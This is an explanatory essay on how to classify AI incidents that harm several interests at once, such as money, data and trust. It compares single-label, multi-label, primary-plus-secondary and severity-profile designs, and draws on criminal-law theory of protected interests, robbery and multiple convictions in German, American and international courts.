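# Classifying AI incidents that harm several distinct interests at once

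## What it means to classify an incident by the interest it harms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. This is close to the definition the OECD adopted in 2024, though some databases also include near misses. Researchers, regulators and volunteer editors have collected thousands of such events and sort them into categories so that others can search and count them. One common way to sort them is by the interest harmed, meaning something a person, group or society has a stake in keeping intact, such as property, privacy, health or trust in an institution. Criminal lawyers use a narrower notion, the protected legal interest, which is an interest that a legal rule exists to protect. Sorting by interest is simple when each incident harms only one, but many incidents harm several.

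In an invented case, fraudsters use recordings of a tax official to clone his voice, then phone taxpayers about an overdue refund. Two hundred people give the cloned voice their account data and lose money. Newspapers report the calls, and for months afterwards people hang up on the tax office's real staff and avoid its phone line. The incident harms the victims' finances, the privacy of their data and public confidence in the tax office, and none of these is obviously the main harm.

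### Cause, type of harm, victim and severity

A full description of the tax-office case has at least four parts. The cause is fraudsters' use of a working voice-cloning program. The types of harm are financial loss, exposure of data and loss of trust. The victims are the 200 people, the tax office and, arguably, every taxpayer who now has a worse way of contacting the office. Severity covers how much money was lost, how sensitive the data were and how long the distrust lasts.

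Everyday labels mix techniques, offences and victims. "Deepfake fraud" combines a technique with an offence, while "child safety" names a victim. Specialist taxonomies can also mix categories. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists 66 types of harm, including "Defamation", "AI Bias" and "Water System Failure". Defamation injures someone's reputation, but bias is a property of a system that can cause several different injuries, and a water system failure is an event whose victims may lose health, money or both.

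Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, divide existing taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm it did. They see no problem with having both, because cause and harm are different aspects of an event and a database can hold a field for each. Cybersecurity officials have done this for years. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018), which EU member states drew up with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate fields for the root cause, the sectors affected and the scale of the impact, which ranges from white (none) to red (very large).

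A classification with separate fields can still omit some harms. The Group tells coders to ignore cascading effects when they fill in the sector. Coders therefore record a virus that brings down mobile networks under communications alone, and its effects on other sectors only raise the colour rating. A similar rule for harms would put the tax-office case under money and record the lost trust only as a few extra points of severity.

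### Four designs

Suppose the list of interests is money, data, trust, health and the environment. The designs differ in what a coder can record about the tax-office case.

Single-label classification gives each incident exactly one category on a given dimension. This requires a rule for choosing the category, and reasonable rules give different results. A coder who records the earliest harm would choose data, because the fraudsters had the account details before they had the money. One who records the largest measurable loss would choose money, and one who records the harm with the widest reach would choose trust. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses an earliest-harm rule for a related dimension, the layer at which harm arose. Coders record only the first layer, whether that is the system's own behaviour, people's use of it, or wider systems such as markets and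 institutions. They would record the tax-office case as harm through use, and that field would not show the damage to an institution.

Multi-label classification assigns an incident every category that applies, without ranking them. Some schemes use it for only one dimension. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, each incident has one risk level and one causal tag but can have several tags for the domain of harm.

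A primary-plus-secondary design names one interest as the primary object, meaning the main target of the incident, and lists the others as secondary. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, uses a similar design in which coders record one harm to individuals and one to a population or institution. In the tax-office case, a coder using that design would record the loss of trust but would still have to leave out the harm to either money or data.

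A severity profile is a set of scores, one for each type of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses such data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, with severity ratings on ten dimensions, including physical harm and privacy. The case and its scores in the table below are invented, and the scores use a scale from 0 to 4.

| Design | Notation | Record for the tax-office case | Possible records with five interests |
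|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label | *f*(*x*) ∈ *H* | money | 5 |
| Multi-label | *F*(*x*) ⊆ *H* | {money, data, trust} | 31 |
| Primary plus secondary | (*p*, *S*), with *p* ∈ *H* and *S* ⊆ *H* \ {*p*} | (money, {data, trust}) | 80 |
| Severity profile | *s*: *H* → {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | money 3, data 2, trust 2, health 0, environment 0 | 3,124 |

Records can mostly be converted only from a more detailed design to a less detailed one. An analyst can turn a severity profile into a multi-label set by listing the interests with a score above zero, and can turn a primary-plus-secondary record into a single label by deleting the secondary part. An analyst who has only the label "money" can't recover the other interests harmed. A profile yields a primary object only if one score is the highest and a 3 for money is comparable to a 3 for trust, which is a value judgement. The last column of the table shows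 the drawback of detail. When more records are possible, two coders have more ways to differ and need to know more about an event, which they often know only from a news story.

### What people use the categories for

Official statisticians classify cases in order to count them, so they want each case to have a single label. *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022), by the United Nations expert committee UNCEISC, requires categories at the same level to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case between them. With multiple labels, a hundred incidents like the tax-office case would produce three hundred labels, and the categories' shares of the incidents would add up to 300 per cent.

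In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose that analysts tracking a particular harm over time first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period. Someone who wants to know how many people a year lose personal data to cloned voices will miss the tax-office case if the database lists it under money. Giving each incident a single label therefore produces shares that add up to 100%, but undercounts any harm that is usually secondary.

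Mengesha and colleagues raise a larger problem that no labelling design can solve: raw counts depend on the amount of use and the willingness to report as well as the rate of harm. In their case study on chatbots and self-harm, they estimate that conversations in which US users sought support rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the system responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other provider, but the count of bad responses can clearly rise while the rate falls.

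Routing a case to an authority requires a lead category. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and The National Network of CSIRTs* (2017) pairs types of incident with articles of international and European law, so that a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can pass a case on in terms that police and prosecutors can use. The tax-office calls resemble two of its types, phishing and false representation (the unauthorised use of an institution's name). The taxonomy links phishing to rules on data protection and electronic commerce, but lists only "N/A" under legal provisions for false representation. The label would therefore determine whether the case reaches the authority with any legal provisions listed. A record with primary and secondary categories suits this use best, because the police can lead on the financial harm while the data protection authority receives a copy.

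A list of harms is not enough to set priorities. The list "money, data, trust" is the same whether 200 people lost their savings or 200,000 did, so an official with one team of investigators also needs a severity score for each harm.

Similar incidents are easier to find when each one can carry several labels. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* (Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, 2016) gives the example of a 290-word newspaper article about a Glasgow art collection, which the news database LexisNexis tags with twelve keywords, from "painting" to "city government". If the article had only one keyword, most people who might want it would never see it. UNCEISC also allows multiple labels in what it calls analytical classifications, which may place an item in several areas and let users choose among them.

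### Measuring whether coders agree

A category is of little use if two people who read the same report choose different ones. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent coders give the same incident the same label. The plain percentage flatters them, because some matches happen by luck, and the usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

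Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "money" and "trust", and each puts 90 under money and 10 under trust. They agree on 85 of the money cases and 5 of the trust cases, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the incidents. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova use this calculation to show how misleading raw agreement can be. Kappa divides the coders' agreement above chance, 0.08, by the maximum possible agreement above chance, 0.18, which gives about 0.44.

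Cohen's kappa assumes one label per incident. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, review methods that allow more than one. Analysts can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no decision, average *P*ₒ and *P*ₑ over all the categories and put the averages into the kappa formula. Or they can calculate proportional overlap, the number of categories both coders chose divided by the number that either chose, and correct it for chance. If one coder records {money, data, trust} for the tax-office case and another records {money, data}, the overlap is two thirds. If the same coders had to pick a single label, one might choose "money" and the other "data", and their agreement on the case would drop to zero even though they hardly differ about what happened.

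Some of the disagreement under single-label schemes is therefore about which harm to rank first rather than about the facts, and a firm rule can remove it. A rule such as "always code the earliest harm" would probably raise kappa, but the record would still leave out the other harms, so a high kappa is evidence only of consistency. In practice, coders fall well short of perfect consistency. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reached an alpha, another measure of agreement, of 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for the failures behind them. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), drawing on experience with a large public collection of incidents, write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions and examples reduce such variation but don't eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and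 personal backgrounds.

### Two open questions

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Adding a residual category makes any taxonomy exhaustive. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted incidents into 20 kinds of language-model vulnerability or marked them "out of scope", the label a biased hiring tool would get. But a residual category can grow to hold most incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would by now have happened to the "other" category in a taxonomy of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

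It is harder to make the categories mutually exclusive. One could merge money, data and trust into a broad category such as "harm from fraud", but that would be too coarse. One could instead create a category for every combination of interests, but five interests make 31 combinations and ten make 1,023, most of which would stay empty. Careful definitions do not help much either. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* defines 66 types of harm that are meant to be mutually exclusive, but even if their meanings don't overlap, one event can still cause several of them. In their own template for incident reports, Sidhu and colleagues ask for harm types with the instruction "select all that apply".

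One solution is to classify each harm instead of each incident. UNCEISC distinguishes the unit that a classification sorts from the unit that statisticians observe. If the classification sorts harms, the tax-office case becomes three records with one category each, and the categories can be both exclusive and fine-grained. But the total number of records is then a count of harms, and counting incidents requires another rule.

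The other open question is the unit of count, the rule for what counts as one incident. It has to settle when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures, or harm spread over many people, make one incident or many. The tax-office case could begin with the cloning of the voice or with the first call, and it could end with the last call or when people trust the phone line again. The template from Sidhu and colleagues defines the end as the date on which the system returned to normal functioning. That definition works well enough for a malfunction but doesn't fit this case, because the voice-cloning program never malfunctioned.

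Paeth and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, with some children going into foster care. The database's editors could record the scandal as one umbrella event or as a separate incident for each family. For repeated failures, they have proposed "incident variants", which involve the same causes and AI systems as an incident already in the database, and broadly the same harms.

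Counting database entries can give a very different total from counting instances of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. These represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because some entries described one person and others summarised a whole platform.

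The choice of what to count as one incident also changes which interests appear to suffer most. If editors enter the tax-office case as one campaign, it adds one incident each to the multi-label counts for money, data and trust. If they enter it once per victim, it adds 200 to money and 200 to data. It then adds nothing to trust unless an editor opens a separate entry for the tax office, because the damage to the phone line did not happen to any one of the 200 people.

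## Robbery and the idea of a primary protected interest

Criminal lawyers have long classified acts that cause several harms, and their usual example is robbery. Suppose a man threatens a courier with a knife and takes her employer's cash box. The employer loses property, while the courier fears for her life. The legislature has to decide which chapter of the penal code should contain robbery. Two related bodies of theory deal with that choice, a German one based on the protected legal interest, or *Rechtsgut*, and a Soviet one based on the object of a crime, a concept that many Chinese lawyers still use.

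### The interest and the thing attacked

The protected legal interest is property in the rule against theft and bodily integrity in the rule against assault. Lawyers distinguish this interest from the physical thing the offender acts on. In the robbery above, the thing is the cash box, and the interest is the employer's property, meaning its legal power to keep the box and decide what happens to it. The robber violated that interest even if the police recover the box unopened and undamaged an hour later, while an employer that smashes its own box violates no property interest.

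In an assault, the thing attacked is hard to distinguish from the interest protected, because a body and its integrity seem to be the same thing. The difference is easier to see in forgery, where the thing is only a sheet of paper but the rule protects people's ability to rely on documents. Similarly, someone who copies a medical database leaves every record in place but still harms the patients' privacy. A coder who sorted incidents by the thing attacked would put a stolen phone and a phone secretly searched for photographs in the same category. Sorting by interest would put the theft under property and the search under privacy.

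Under the theory, the forbidden conduct must also be able to violate the interest that the legislature wants to protect (Ouwerkerk, 2022, *Old wine in a new bottle*). A coder could apply the same check to every label by stating how the event could have damaged the corresponding interest.

### Main, additional and optional objects

Soviet jurists described the object of a crime as a social relation. *Object Expansion Theory* (Han, 2024), a Chinese preprint, gives a current version of this definition, in which the object is the orderly social relations that the criminal law protects and the crime infringes. It is one of four elements of every crime, alongside the outward act and its results, the offender, and the offender's state of mind. The word can mislead English readers because it never refers to the thing taken, such as a cash box, for which Russian and Chinese lawyers have a separate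 term.

The theory ranks objects by how general they are, and then ranks the direct objects of a single offence against each other.

| Term | Meaning | In robbery |
|---|---|---|
| General object | Everything the criminal law protects | The same as for every other offence |
| Generic object | The group of related interests behind one chapter of the code | Property relations |
| Direct object | The particular interest or interests that one offence harms | The owner's property and the threatened person's safety |
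| Main direct object | The direct object that decides the chapter | Property |
| Additional direct object | Another interest that the offence always harms or endangers | Life, health or freedom |
| Optional direct object | An interest that only some instances of the offence harm | Privacy of the home, if the robber breaks in |

Theft has a simple object because it has only one direct object, meaning the interest the law protects against that offence. Robbery has a complex object because it has at least two. The main object determines the offence's place in the code, since it must fall within the chapter's generic object, the broader interest that the chapter protects. The additional object need not fall within it, so the threat to the victim's safety can raise the robber's sentence without changing which chapter the offence belongs to.

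This is close to the primary-plus-secondary design for AI incidents, with the main object as the primary interest. The theory also divides secondary interests into those that an offence always harms and those that it harms only sometimes. That division makes sense for a type of event but not for a single event, which either harms an interest or does not. For the type "fraud with a cloned voice", money might be the main object and trust in an institution an optional one, at stake only when the voice belongs to an official. The tax-office case is a single event that harmed trust, so the label "optional" does not apply there.

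The same interest can rank differently in two neighbouring offences. In Russia's criminal code, the basic form of open theft involves no violence. If the thief uses some force, the sentence rises, so the victim's bodily safety is an optional object. Robbery, a separate offence, is an attack with dangerous violence, or the threat of it, in order to steal, so the victim's safety is an additional object.

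Han examines offences that carry a heavier penalty because they had a worse result, such as a robbery in which someone dies. Han describes their structure as one offender, one act, one state of mind and two results, and argues that the aggravated crime differs from the basic one in its object, which has expanded to include life. By Han's count, Chinese law has 24 common basic crimes of this kind. Han also argues that the offender needs no separate fault for the death. Scholars who analyse such crimes as an intentional offence combined with a negligent one would reject this second claim, but they could accept Han's description of the objects.

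A robbery that kills someone therefore stays in the property chapter. Anyone who knows only the chapter cannot tell that a person died, because the death affects only the penalty. The European cybersecurity taxonomy's rule on cascading effects loses information in the same way.

### Where legislatures put robbery

China's legislature treats robbery as a property offence. In China Daily's English text of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 263 opens Chapter V, "Crimes Against Property", just before the article on theft. It covers anyone who takes public or private property "by violence, coercion or any other method". The normal sentence is three to ten years in prison. Eight circumstances, including serious injury, a large sum of money, the use of a gun and impersonation of a police officer, raise the sentence to between ten years in prison and death.

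American practice is less uniform. CALI's *Property Crimes*, a chapter of a criminal law casebook, covers robbery alongside theft and arson because all three partly concern property. It adds that robbery is often classified as a violent crime or a crime against the person, and that states put it under different headings. Germany's criminal code has a separate section for robbery and extortion, which avoids the choice between property and person. Statisticians also have to choose a category for robbery.

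California's legislature put robbery under crimes against the person and theft under crimes against property. Even so, whether someone who used force committed robbery can depend entirely on how they obtained the property. In *People v. Williams* (2013), which CALI reprints, Demetrius Williams used re-encoded payment cards to buy gift cards at a Walmart, then pushed a security guard on his way out. A jury convicted him of four counts of robbery, but California's Supreme Court held that these convictions could not stand. Robbery requires larceny, a taking without the owner's consent, and Williams had committed a different kind of theft, by false pretences. The case also had two victims, Walmart and the guard, so a scheme that records only one victim per incident would have to leave one of them out.

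### What makes an object "main"

Lawyers can fairly easily list the interests that robbery harms. They need a criterion to rank them, and the obvious criteria produce different rankings.

One possible criterion for the primary interest is the offender's purpose. The robber wants the cash box and uses the knife to get it, so property is the main object and the courier's safety is an additional one. This criterion probably best explains why robbery seems to belong with theft. It would also make money the primary object in the tax-office case, since the fraudsters had no interest in damaging the tax office. But the offender's purpose doesn't reflect what the victims lost, and the courier is unlikely to think the cash box mattered most. Many AI incidents also have no offender. If a hospital's software wrongly sends patients home, nobody set out to harm their health, so the criterion cannot be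 applied.

The legislature's purpose is no better a guide to which interest is primary. Theft and assault would be crimes even without a law on robbery, so a separate offence presumably exists because the combination is worse than either part. That is a reason to care about both interests.

Judged by gravity, the primary interest that robbery law protects is the person. In China, stealing a relatively large amount normally carries up to three years in prison, while the sentence for robbery starts at three years. Snatching property openly carries the same basic penalty as theft, but anyone who does it with a weapon, like a thief who turns violent to escape arrest, faces the penalties for robbery. Most of the extra punishment is evidently for the danger to people. By this criterion, China's legislature was wrong to put robbery in the chapter on property crimes.

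Gravity also varies from one robbery to the next. A robber may stab someone for a cheap phone, or take millions from a bank after a single threat. Article 263 lists serious injury and a large sum as grounds for the same higher range of sentences. If coders applied the criterion case by case, some robberies would count as crimes against the person and others as property crimes. That might suit a database meant to record the worst harm in each event, but it would make the number of robberies in either category hard to interpret.

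The constancy criterion requires the main object to be one that the offence harms every time. This excludes optional objects, such as public confidence in the police when a robber poses as an officer. It doesn't settle whether property or the person is the main object under Article 263, because the definition requires both a taking and some form of coercion. In Russia, the main object would be the person under this criterion, because robbery there is complete as soon as the attack begins, even if the robber takes nothing. Every completed robbery therefore endangers someone, but some cause no loss of property. Russia's legislature nevertheless put the offence in the property chapter.

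The remaining criterion is legislative choice. Property is the main object of robbery in China because the legislature put robbery in the property chapter. This criterion always gives an answer, and a court or clerk can apply it without any theory. But it is circular as an explanation, because the main object was supposed to determine the chapter. "Main" then means only that a legislature adopted a convention. Such conventions are useful for finding and counting cases, but they are not evidence that property was the more important loss.

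Users of an incident database likewise need to know whether coders filled in a "primary harm" field by purpose, by gravity or by some other rule before they can interpret it.

### Whether trust in an institution is a protected interest

Everyone accepts that property and bodily safety are interests, but whether trust is one is more doubtful. Under Chinese law, the tax-office calls look like fraud, a property crime under Article 266. They also resemble the offence in Article 279, impersonating a state functionary to defraud someone, which is in the chapter on public order and carries a heavier penalty if the offender poses as a police officer. The location of Article 279 implies that posing as an official harms something besides the victim's property. How courts deal with one act that fits several offences is a separate question.

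The best-known definition of a protected legal interest covers both individual and public interests. In *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny* ("goods-in-law" is his translator's term for protected legal interests), the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin includes whatever people need to develop freely and exercise their basic rights, and whatever a state built on that aim needs to function, such as an intact judiciary and administration. To link the two kinds of interest, Roxin cites his colleague Helmut Frister's point that violating an individual interest directly limits one person's opportunities, while violating a public interest indirectly limits everyone's.

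Roland Hefendehl developed the case for treating trust as a protected interest in his 2002 book on collective legal interests, *Kollektive Rechtsgüter im Strafrecht*. He calls an interest collective if it cannot be divided into personal shares. A currency's reliability, for example, benefits everyone who uses the currency, and no one owns a portion of it. Some institutions, such as currencies and public offices, work partly because people trust them. A banknote has value only because people expect others to accept it, so a counterfeiter attacks the currency as well as the shopkeeper who takes the false note. Similarly, one bribe does not stop a public office from functioning, but people who believe its decisions are for sale have less reason to follow its procedures.

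Critics reply that some collective interests are fictions that restate individual interests in grander terms. Under a test by Luís Greco, which Roxin endorses, lawyers may not name a collective interest as what a rule protects if harming it always also harms an individual interest. "Public security" would fail this test as a separate interest protected by robbery law, because every robbery that damages it also harms a particular person. "Public health" would fail too if it meant only the sum of everyone's health. In a multi-label database, a label for such a fictitious interest would not record any additional harm.

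Trust in the tax office passes the test. Suppose all 200 people recognise the cloned voice as a fake and hang up without losing anything. If newspapers report the calls, taxpayers may still stop answering calls from the real staff. Some may later miss a refund as a result, but the loss of trust could have occurred without that further harm.

CALI notes that laws against property crime often seem to protect abstract interests in trust, security or "civil order" as well as owners' rights. If so, even an ordinary theft harms trust. A coder who counted trust in this abstract sense as a protected interest would have to record harm to it in almost every incident involving dishonesty. Roxin's guidelines exclude interests that are too abstract to grasp, though he leaves the threshold to be settled by argument over particular laws.

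Scholars also dispute whether trust is anything more than a feeling. Klaus Volk argues that it isn't. Since punishment is supposed to reinforce citizens' trust in the law, he concludes that the criminal law already protects feelings, and that the concept of a legal interest should expand to include them. Roxin answers that the law should protect only people's trust that the state guarantees their safety and the institutions on which it depends. If the law protected whatever people feel strongly about, he argues, it would restrict others' freedom and cause new conflicts.

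Roxin's answer suggests that a coder might judge harm to trust by whether people can and do still rely on the institution. A fall in the share of taxpayers who answer the office's calls would be much stronger evidence of this harm than a poll in which people say the scam made them angry.

### The dispute over what the theory can forbid

Roxin uses legal-interest theory to judge criminal law as well as describe it. He argues that a prohibition is illegitimate if the conduct harms neither anyone's free development nor the social conditions for it. West Germany punished consensual sex between adult men until 1969. In Roxin's view, the punishment was wrong even when most people approved of it, because the conduct harmed no one's interests. He makes the same argument against punishing people who possess drugs for their own use and doctors who transplant a kidney from a living donor to a stranger.

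The German Federal Constitutional Court refused to adopt this limit in 2008, when it upheld the ban on sex between adult siblings. According to Roxin, the court held that only the constitution, not the theory, could restrict the legislature's powers. The court still named interests that the ban protected, including the family, sexual self-determination and hereditary health. Roxin calls this a self-contradiction, but it may not be, since a judge can ask what a law protects without believing that every law must protect something of the right kind.

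Other critics object to the theory itself. Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg considers the concept too vague for analysis, and sees no constitutional argument against an elected parliament punishing merely immoral behaviour. Markus Dubber finds Roxin's version "rather toothless", because the offences that fail its test are exotic or obsolete. Roxin responds by citing six disputed prohibitions, most of them still debated when he wrote. He ties the theory to the constitution through the principle of proportionality, under which a punishment must be suitable, necessary and reasonable for its aim. But he concedes that scholars have hardly clarified when a law without a protected interest becomes unconstitutional, and calls this an undeniable weakness.

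Günther Jakobs argues that criminal law protects the validity of norms rather than interests. In his view, the legal meaning of a killing is the killer's denial that others' lives must be respected. Roxin replies that people want valid norms to prevent real injuries. Under Jakobs's account, coders could still sort offences by the norm that the offender denied, but "robbery is forbidden" is a single norm, so this would not show which interests a robbery harmed.

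Legal interests can be used for classification regardless of who wins these arguments. Ouwerkerk distinguishes formal and critical uses of the concept. Lawyers who use it formally accept whatever interests the legislature has chosen to protect, and use them to arrange offences and interpret their wording. Those who use it critically argue about what the legislature may punish. The 2008 decision concerned only the critical use. The editors of an incident database can list harm to privacy without deciding whether anyone should be punished for it.

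Formal classification can still have large consequences. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide offence of rape. The treaty article it relied on lists the areas of crime on which the EU can legislate. Rape is not among them, so the Commission placed it under a listed area, the sexual exploitation of women. Ouwerkerk cites Rigotti, who argued that this framing failed to protect all victims equally and that the law should protect every individual's sexual autonomy. The choice of interest affected both whether the EU could act and whom the law would cover. Several governments rejected the legal basis, and the directive the EU adopted in 2024 left the offence out.

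A lawyer using the formal approach can look up which interests the legislature chose to protect, but no legislature has enacted such a list for AI incidents as a whole. Database editors therefore have to choose the interests themselves, which raises some of the critics' questions about vagueness and fictitious collective interests.

### Legal interests harmed by AI systems

Legal scholars already describe AI harms as violations of protected interests. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, lists life, bodily integrity and privacy among the legal interests that the use of AI may gravely violate. Preetz (2025), in *Rechtsgutsverletzungen durch KI-Systeme im Spiegel der Funktion des Strafrechts*, a book on such violations, regards them as an inevitable result of the wide use of AI. Preetz begins with a theory of *Generalvertrauen*, or general trust, and examines whether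 criminal law can maintain it by holding humans or AI systems themselves responsible. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of another book on the subject, counts Preetz among the majority of authors who reject criminal responsibility for AI itself.

General trust in this sense has a different role from trust in a tax office. Attributing responsibility is meant to maintain it, whether the AI system injured a patient or exposed someone's data. It therefore doesn't belong on a list of harms beside health and privacy, because it would apply to every serious incident and so wouldn't help tell them apart.

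Claims that AI has damaged this broader trust also need evidence. Quarck, whose book Spilgies reviews, argues for punishing highly capable AI systems partly because people would lose trust in legal norms if nobody responded to a machine's wrongdoing. Spilgies objects that this assumes what Quarck has to prove. People would lose trust in a norm only if they already saw the machine as a being that can defy norms, and the same reasoning could justify punishing young children. A coder who adds "loss of trust" to an incident merely because an AI system did something wrong makes a similar assumption. In the tax-office case, the loss of trust can be checked, because the office can count how many people still pick up the phone.

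## How courts convict for several offences arising from one act

A court can convict someone of several offences for a single act, even though a legislature can put an offence such as robbery in only one chapter of its code. Lawyers use the term concurrence for cases where one act meets the definitions of several offences. The court needs a rule for deciding which offences to name in its verdict. Such rules are the law's version of multi-label classification, and judges have been refining them since the nineteenth century.

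### The international tribunals

In September 1998 the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu of genocide and crimes against humanity. Akayesu was the mayor of Taba, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu*. Several convictions concerned the same killings, so the judges had to explain why they could convict twice on the same facts. They accepted any one of three grounds: the offences have different elements (the facts a prosecutor has to prove), the provisions protect different interests, or both convictions are needed to describe fully what the accused did.

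A killing during the genocide met the condition that the two laws protect different interests, because the law on genocide protects groups from extermination and the law on crimes against humanity protects civilians from persecution. The ground that both convictions are needed to describe fully what the accused did is much looser, because a second conviction nearly always adds something to the description. A court relying on this ground alone would rarely have a reason to leave an offence out.

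The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set a narrower test in its appeal judgment in *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001), known as Čelebići after the prison camp where the crimes took place. The trial judges had convicted three men of both grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and violations of the laws or customs of war for the same acts. The appeal judges held that a court may enter both convictions only if each offence has a materially distinct element, meaning one that requires proof of a fact the other offence does not. If only one offence has such an element, the court convicts under that more specific provision alone.

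The judges then compared the offences pair by pair. Wilful killing, a grave breach, requires the victim to be a "protected person", in this case roughly a civilian in the hands of an enemy power. Murder, as a violation of the laws of war, requires only that the victim was taking no active part in the hostilities. Every protected person meets that condition, but not everyone who meets it is a protected person. Only wilful killing therefore requires an extra fact, so the judges kept the convictions for wilful killing and dismissed those for murder. They reached the same result for three more pairs, including torture under both headings.

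The appeal judges justified the narrower test by fairness to the accused and by the principle that only distinct crimes justify several convictions. The test does not consider the interests that each offence protects. An earlier trial chamber, in the Kupreškić case, had used those interests as a secondary check after comparing the elements of the offences. Two of the five appeal judges wrote a separate and dissenting opinion on the issue.

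The test can also require a second conviction. *Cumulative convictions*, a case-law collection from the IRMCT, the tribunals' successor body, includes the appeal of Pavle Strugar, a general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The charges included devastation without military necessity, attacks on civilian objects and destruction of cultural property. The appeal judges found that each offence had a materially distinct element and that the trial judges were wrong not to convict him of all of them.

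### The American test

Two of the men in Čelebići had based their appeal on *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a man's sale of eight grains of morphine. The sale broke one section of a narcotics law because the drug did not come from its original stamped package, and another because the buyer had given no written order. Each section required proof of a fact that the other did not, so the Court counted two offences. The man was also convicted of a sale the day before, and he received three consecutive five-year terms. The Court said this seemed unduly severe but upheld the sentence.

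Both sections existed to help enforce the same stamp tax, so the U.S. Supreme Court counted two offences against what was arguably one interest. It went further in *Gore v. United States* (1958), upholding three consecutive prison terms for a single sale of narcotics. The sale violated three laws with the same purpose, outlawing nonmedicinal sales, but Congress had passed them at different times and given each its own punishment.

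The same test can also merge offences against different interests. In *Whalen v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out consecutive sentences for a rape and for a killing committed in the course of it. Proving the killing offence, as the law defined it, required proving the rape, so the rape offence required no additional fact. If prosecutors had relied on a definition of murder that did not mention rape, both offences would have passed the test. The number of labels thus depends on how a legislature drafted its definitions, and only loosely on how many interests the offender harmed.

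### Section 52 of the German code

German judges begin by assuming that they should name every offence. Under section 52 of the Criminal Code, in the English text published by the legal information service juris, the court imposes only one penalty for an act that violates several criminal statutes. It sets that penalty under the statute that carries the most severe one, but may not go below the minimum that any of the others allows. A single-label scheme would probably record only the most serious offence, whereas the German verdict lists the others too.

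The German Federal Court of Justice explains in BGH (2019) that naming the offences together has a clarifying function, because the verdict shows which norms the offender violated. The additional offences can also affect the sentence. According to *Was ist Gesetzeskonkurrenz*, by the criminal lawyer Ingeborg Puppe (University of Bonn), they count as aggravating factors within the range set by the most severe statute.

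These verdicts can list many offences. In *4 StR 550/25* (2026), the BGH found a defendant guilty of six: aggravated gang theft, property damage, theft, forgery of documents, driving without a licence and a breach of the compulsory insurance law. The trial court had treated the events as two cases, but the BGH combined them under one verdict and removed one of the two penalties. This is the unit-of-count problem again, because the judges had to decide what was one act before they could decide how many labels it should have. For separate acts, sections 53 and 54 prescribe an aggregate sentence, which is normally longer than the most severe individual sentence but no longer than the sum of them all.

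### When one offence absorbs another

German courts make three exceptions, called speciality, subsidiarity and consumption, when one offence already covers everything that was wrong with the act. BGH (2025) describes their purpose as preventing a court from counting essentially the same wrongdoing twice.

Under speciality, an offence displaces another if it contains all the other's elements and at least one more. A teaching outline from FU Berlin gives the example of robbery, which displaces both theft and coercion. The Čelebići rule on the more specific provision works in much the same way.

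An offence is subsidiary if it applies only when no other does. One offence may be subsidiary to another because they cover different stages or intensities of an attack on the same interest. If someone first endangers a person and then injures them, convicting them of the injury offence is enough.

Consumption is harder to apply because it depends on what usually happens rather than on definitions. The defendant in the 2019 decision helped drivers who had lost their licences by altering reports on their fitness to drive. He and his accomplices removed the rivets and seals and replaced the unfavourable pages. The trial court convicted him of both forgery and damaging documents. These offences protect different interests, since forgery law protects everyone's ability to rely on documents and the law against damaging documents protects a person's right to use a particular document as proof.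 The BGH nevertheless kept only the forgery conviction, because nobody can alter a genuine document without also damaging it as evidence.

The court had reached the opposite result for burglary in BGH (2018). Burglars often break doors and windows, and some judges had treated this damage as a typical side effect that the theft conviction covered, at least when the damage was small compared with the loot. The court used an example to show the problem with this view. A burglar forces the bathroom windows of two identical flats, doing €500 of damage to each. He finds only cigarettes and an identity card in the first flat, and a laptop worth €1,500 in the second. Under this view, he would be convicted of burglary and property damage for the first flat but only of burglary for the second, even though he did the same damage there and stole more.

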